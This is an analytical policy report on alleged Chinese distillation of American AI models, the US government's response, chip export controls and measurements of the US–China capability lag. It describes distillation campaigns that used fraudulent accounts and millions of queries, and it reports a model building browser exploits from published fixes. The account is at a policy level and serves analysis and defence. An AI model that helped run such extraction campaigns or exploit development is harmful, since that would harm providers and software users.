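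Developers gave few numbers until February 2026. That month, according to Lawfare, Google disclosed an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI also sent the House Select Committee on China a memo that month describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted by Mahmood, a witness before the committee. Anthropic published the most detailed account and added to it later in the year. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the September figures from both companies.

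| Reported by | Accused | Exchanges or requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Anthropic, Jun 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 |
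| OpenAI, Sep 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, possibly among others | 16,000 | Over 4,000 |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The OpenAI case concerned the model's reasoning, which the company withholds from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that nobody broke the company's encryption or compromised a database. The company wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group, and the 16,000 requests were attempts and did not necessarily succeed.

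In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and said that Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

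### Replies and outside checks

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek said in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper, that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers at that stage. China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. American AI companies face lawsuits over training on copyrighted books and articles, which makes the double-standard charge harder to dismiss.

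Outsiders can verify little of this. SCSP warns that the numbers come from the providers and that nobody has independently checked them. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services, but the companies have not published logs. The agencies' advisory makes the claims somewhat more credible because the agencies have access to intelligence, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the advisory rests on the companies' own reports.

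The best independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that distillation had moved from experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents confirm that Chinese companies train on American models' outputs, but they don't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts or the size of the campaigns.

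A later claim has less support. In October 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report depends on unnamed sources, and that similar answers alone do not prove one model learned from another.

### How much it explains

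A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The reported volumes help to test these claims. The Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the four companies in February and June add up to about 45 million. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, they contain:

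45,000,000 × 2,000 = 90 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the whole collection equals about 0.6 percent of that training data. Answers from long programming sessions could be several times longer, and the companies also queried other American models, but the total would probably still be far too small to replace that first stage of training. It is more than enough for the later stage, in which developers teach a model to reason and use tools, since DeepSeek's student models needed only 800,000 examples.

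DeepSeek's own research also counts against the official's claim. DeepSeek raised its base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent through trial and error, without examples from a teacher model. Other teams have since reproduced the effect on smaller models. Some of the base model's ability may have come from AI-written text in its training data, but that text doesn't account for most of the improvement.

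The case of Kimi K3 is less clear. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from July 1, and by July 24 the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying it. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them, which is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one.

This evidence suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up quickly on particular new skills, such as long programming tasks, and that they build most of the underlying model themselves. It can't show how large the benefit is. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not establish how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The Chinese laboratories could measure the benefit by training the same base model with and without American outputs, but no one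 else has the models and data to do that.

### The federal response

The White House science office, OSTP, issued its memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026. In it, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He promised four things:

- The government will tell American developers who is trying to distill their models and how.
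- It will help companies coordinate their defenses.
- It will work with them on best practices for finding and stopping the campaigns.
- It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum is a policy statement that announced no penalties, according to The Next Web. In it, Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

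NSPM-11, which followed in June, does not define the "malicious distillation attacks" that its partnerships are meant to counter, although it defines eleven other terms. It also orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. That intelligence could eventually show how much Chinese laboratories depend on American models' outputs.

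In April, the State Department told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Developers exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have been cautious because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, in which they said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress could then put that protection into law.

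The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a week later. Within 180 days of enactment, the administration would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks or supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and update its assessment every year for three years. Officials would have to vote on whether to add those responsible to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets.

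In early December, sponsors cleared three export-control measures for the annual defense bill, but this bill was not among them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The tools and their limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks this rule, but recovering money from a company in China is much harder. A laboratory that buys access from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright gives providers little protection, because American law requires human authorship and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor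 Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

Providers can require customers to prove their identity, but Lawfare describes a large market in false identities and resold access. That market also serves Chinese students, professors and programmers who want to use the models. Stricter checks would therefore burden honest customers without reliably identifying rival laboratories.

Blocking suspicious requests may work better. Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK. The company measured this itself and can only count the campaigns it detects. Sources in the same article say the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI. If that is right, one company's defenses mostly move the problem to its competitors, which is the best argument for letting the companies share information.

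Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned on July 23 that Entity List designations and sanctions "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. As of early December, no Chinese model developer was known to have been listed for distillation. It is doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export, so a listing would not clearly cover a hosted model's answers and would mainly punish past distillation.

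Financial sanctions would hurt more, because they can freeze a company's assets and cut it off from American customers and banks. They would also disrupt American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, could do considerable damage, and Beijing has promised to retaliate.

Criminal law covers only some of this conduct. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, prosecutors can't use the main computer-crime statute against someone just because they used a system they had permission to access for a forbidden purpose. Trade-secret law might protect a model's hidden reasoning, but it is unlikely to protect the answers a provider sells to the public. Wire fraud is a better charge when someone lies to open accounts, but the engineers who ordered the work are probably in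 China, out of reach of American courts. Resellers in other countries would be easier to arrest.

Chip licenses may offer the most practical leverage. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urges the administration to address the link between distillation and access to advanced semiconductors. BIS decides applications for H200s case by case, so it can apparently refuse a company that it believes has distilled American models. The companies it had approved by May 2026 included Alibaba, which Anthropic alleges ran a distillation campaign between April 22 and June 5. A refusal would hurt a company only while Beijing allows it to import the chips.

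## Judging whether the controls slow the spread

Refusing a chip license achieves something only if a foreign rival ends up with less capability than it would otherwise have had, so BIS can't measure the effect of its refusals just by counting them. The rival may reach a given capability later, or reach it on time but have too few chips to use it on a large scale, or fewer foreign groups may have the capability at all.

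A chip shortage can limit how much a laboratory uses a capability without much delaying it or keeping it from spreading. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has enough chips to train one strong model but too few to serve millions of customers. It gets the capability almost on schedule but makes little use of it. If it then publishes the weights, anyone with a few servers can run the model, and many more groups have the capability. The shortage may encourage publication, because a company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue when others host its model.

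In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign account from two Anthropic models within hours, but the ban probably had little effect on when a Chinese developer would finish its own model.

Which result matters most depends on the danger. A group planning one intrusion into a power company needs few chips, so officials have to delay the capability or keep it away from that group. A government that wants thousands of AI agents to work on weapons, or on its next model, needs a great deal of computing power, so a shortage would hold it back even if its model were as good as the best American one.

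Most published evidence is about delay rather than adoption, because anyone can test a public model but only the companies know how much their customers use it. CAISI did measure adoption in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and found that downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. Downloads are a crude measure, since someone can download a model and never run it. But downloads rose while the models trailed the best American ones in almost every test, so the lag did not stop the models from spreading.

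### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them.

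That is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference corresponds to:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Estimates from the same index therefore range from four to seven months, depending on the definition. Comparing closed with open models is also not the same as comparing American with Chinese ones, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and several American companies publish weights. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

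Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of recent open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute used 70 tests of specific skills (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between two models from August and November 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to complete a long series of steps.

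CAISI has evaluated Chinese models one at a time. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, explains its method in more detail. CAISI (2026) treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from the pattern of successes. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

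p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had better odds by a factor of:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

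Two months later, the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking, so it lagged by about six months overall and four in hacking. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so for about half of the flaws.

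The institutes also let K3 attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. K3's place in the overall cyber ranking is uncertain because the institutes derived it from ExploitBench alone.

In the autumn, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed two newer results. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The best open model in hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months.

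| Published by | Model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
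| Epoch AI, Sep 2026 | Best open-weight | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October estimate of the gap in hacking is longer than most of the summer estimates. Epoch and the two institutes used different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the gap grew, but it gives some reason to doubt that the narrowing AISI saw in July has continued.

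### Why the measurements disagree

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state, but honest data can easily produce a low percentage too, because scores on an old test can't differ much once every good model answers nearly all the questions. In CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 led by 6 percentage points on a well-known set of science questions and by 34 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

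The measured lag also depends on the date, because a lag measured on the day of a Chinese release is the shortest it will be until the next one. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page that uses the same company's index, gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months at release. That is how long GPT-5.4, the American model it matched, had been out, but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both. Epoch's daily average avoids this timing problem because it includes the months between releases.

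Developers also know the public tests and can train for them. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a longer lag than its scores implied, three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can overstate the gap if the testers rent an open model from a host that runs it badly.

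CAISI avoided that mistake by running the Chinese models on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores. Small choices in testing still affect scores. In its mathematics tests, CAISI gave the models a prompt that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda because it is part of the US government. CAISI's May chart showed a widening gap between the US and China, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant one. The objection is reasonable, but CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results. In July, it also reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which would be surprising if it were determined to make Chinese models look weak.

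None of these comparisons includes every model that American companies have built but not released. If developers hold back their best models for longer, the gap between public American and Chinese models shrinks even though no Chinese model has improved. Government testing could have the same effect, because a review that delays an American release by 30 days shortens the measured lag by up to 30 days. Officials who judge their controls by this lag could then conclude that the controls are failing when the reviews have shortened it.

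### What six months amounts to

A lag in months says little about ability unless one also knows how fast the leading models are improving. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a doubling time of about four months. A rival that trails by six months is then behind by a factor of:

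2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

If the best American model can handle a 16-hour task, the rival's model can handle one of a little under six hours. Three more months of delay would give:

2^(9 ÷ 4) ≈ 4.8

The rival's limit falls to about three hours and 20 minutes. Each additional three months of lag multiplies the American lead by about 1.7. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If capability doubled only every seven months, the lead would be a factor of 1.8 with a six-month lag and 2.4 with a nine-month lag. The same control therefore gives a larger relative advantage when the leading models are improving quickly.

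The rival still reaches the 16-hour task eventually, and when it does matters to defenders. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A rival model can also help attackers while American models are still better. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update. Epoch reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

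Three extra months would have helped here only if someone had used them, for example if browser makers had shortened the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. Otherwise, the delay would have postponed the harm without reducing it.

### Computing power and Huawei's chips

The United States and China are much further apart in computing power than in benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 percent. Those clusters represented only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have had good reason not to disclose theirs. The estimate also counts clusters by location, so a Malaysian data center used by Chinese customers counts as Malaysian.

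Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. These are two of the smaller Chinese developers, however, and ByteDance and Alibaba can afford far more. Low spending also doesn't prove a shortage of chips, since a young company may have less money.

Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller amount of training computation. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge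 amount to research. Such statements might be a bid for sympathy or subsidies, but they are consistent with the prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled and licensed servers.

#### How many chips Huawei makes, and how good they are

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By the Townhall figures cited earlier, it shipped more than that in the first half of 2025. Both numbers could be roughly right, because Huawei had a stockpile and could ship chips from it without making new ones. The research center CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's processors, ordered by customers that were secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. Estimates also differ because some count pieces of silicon and others count finished chips,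 and each Ascend 910C contains two pieces.

The 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is:

780 × 16 = 12,480

On this measure, a Huawei 910C equals 79 percent of an H200 and 35 percent of a B200. If Huawei ships 1.14 million chips in 2026, as its pace in the first half suggests, and all of them are 910Cs, they will equal about 900,000 H200s. The real figure is probably lower, because Huawei also sells weaker chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who has criticized the sales to China, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He favors strict controls, but the direction of his forecast is plausible, because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer can't buy the best chipmaking machines and Huawei struggles to get enough fast memory.

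Huawei partly makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips, has about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so electricity use matters less there than the number of chips.

Software is a bigger handicap for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will use domestic ones at extra cost when they have to. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei engineers,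 but had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

### Whether a short gap means failure

Critics can point out that Washington has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and that Chinese models are still only months behind. Efficiency seems to have made up for much of the shortage. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it calls the second number speculative. CAISI found the two models about equally capable. If these figures are right, DeepSeek matched an eight-month-old American model with about a seventh of the computation, roughly the amount a single foreign data center just under BIS's new rental threshold could supply in a year. Interconnects' essay *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls Z.ai's skill the simplest explanation for how a model as small as GLM-5.3 can compete with the leading American ones.

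Supporters reply that the gap would be shorter without the controls. With ten times the chips, Chinese laboratories are skilled enough that they might be level or ahead. A developer with few chips can also get a good benchmark score by concentrating them on one training run, but this can leave too few for experiments and customers. Supporters therefore expect limits on computing power to affect the use of models before they affect test scores.

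There is some evidence that the chip controls limit how many customers Chinese developers can serve. In January 2026, Z.ai restricted new subscriptions to its programming service because it was short of computing power. However, American companies also limit heavy users when demand jumps, so one episode of rationing doesn't prove much. The effect may also have been small until recently, because a shortage of chips for serving customers does little harm to a developer whose model few customers want. The harm grows once the model is good enough to do paid work, and Chinese models seem to have reached that point only in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that companies pay Anthropic for.

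As usually stated, the supporters' argument is too easy to defend, because whatever the gap is, it could have been larger or smaller without controls. The argument becomes testable if supporters say where the shortage should show. They should expect Chinese developers to trail more in large-scale use, long tasks and the number of experiments than on short exam questions. The longer lag that AISI found on simulated networks and CAISI's results on PortBench fit that prediction. But they also fit the simpler explanation that developers train for well-known public tests and so do worse on private programming tests and simulated networks.

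Comparing Chinese developers with others that trail the Americans gives mixed evidence about the controls. France's Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford but has not matched the best Chinese models, so access to chips is not enough on its own. Chips may still matter for companies that already have the engineers and customers.

The most informative comparison would be between Chinese companies of similar strength, only some of which receive more chips. The H200 licenses come close to this, but the companies compared have to be chosen carefully because BIS and Beijing did not pick the recipients at random. If the companies that have received H200s since August 2026 release better models, run more experiments or cut their prices faster than similar companies without them, chips were holding them back. If nothing changes within a year or so, the critics' case becomes much stronger. The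 comparison should count only chips in use, not those in storage in Hong Kong.

Frequent policy changes make even this difficult. Washington has changed its rules on computing power for Chinese companies about every ten months since October 2022. A company may need a year or more to install a cluster, run its experiments and train a model, so a model released in 2026 was developed with chips bought under several sets of rules. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips when they expected a restriction, which made each new control look weaker at first than it was. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips complicate the comparison further, because a company that is officially short of chips may have used them to make up part of the shortfall.

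The difference in ability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. The leading models have improved faster since late 2024, so seven months now represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2023. Chinese developers also had to speed up to stay seven months behind. The critics can count that as proof of resilience, while the supporters can say that Chinese developers would have caught up in the same period if they had had enough chips.

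### What the controls have cost

China's government was funding domestic chips long before the controls, though its spending rose after them. Its national semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and only the last round followed the October 2022 rule. The controls probably had more effect on Chinese chip buyers than on the state. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips for years, but the risk that Washington could suddenly cut off the supply gave them a reason to accept the inconvenience of using Huawei's. Since Beijing now also presses them to buy Chinese chips, removing the American controls would not bring all of that business back to Nvidia.

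China's retaliation is easier to connect to a specific American decision. On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced broad export restrictions on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Washington had to suspend the rule to get Beijing to lift those restrictions temporarily.

The losses to American suppliers are well documented, though companies have an interest in describing them as large. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. Besides the $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s, it said the April 2025 restriction had cost it $2.5 billion in sales in one quarter and would cost it about $8 billion in the next. Its total revenue still grew quickly because customers elsewhere bought everything it could supply, but the loss would be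 more serious in a weaker market.

Smaller suppliers can't always find another customer. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls in the years before 2024. It found that the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would have predicted, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their revenue and employment also declined, and they generally did not replace the lost customers with new ones in friendly countries. The study covers controls on many technologies, so it can't isolate the cost of the AI rules.

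The evidence that controls push allies toward independence is weaker. European politicians called for their own AI after the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models, but the European Commission had already announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilize 200 billion euros for AI, including 20 billion for very large data centers, mainly because Europe was falling behind. Those data centers will probably run on Nvidia chips, so even a successful program would reduce European dependence on American models and cloud companies more than on American hardware. The damage would be clearer if allied governments canceled American contracts or moved important services to Chinese open-weight models and cited the risk of a cutoff. No government appears to have done this on a large scale by early December 2026, but public contracts often run for several years, and the ban was only six months old.
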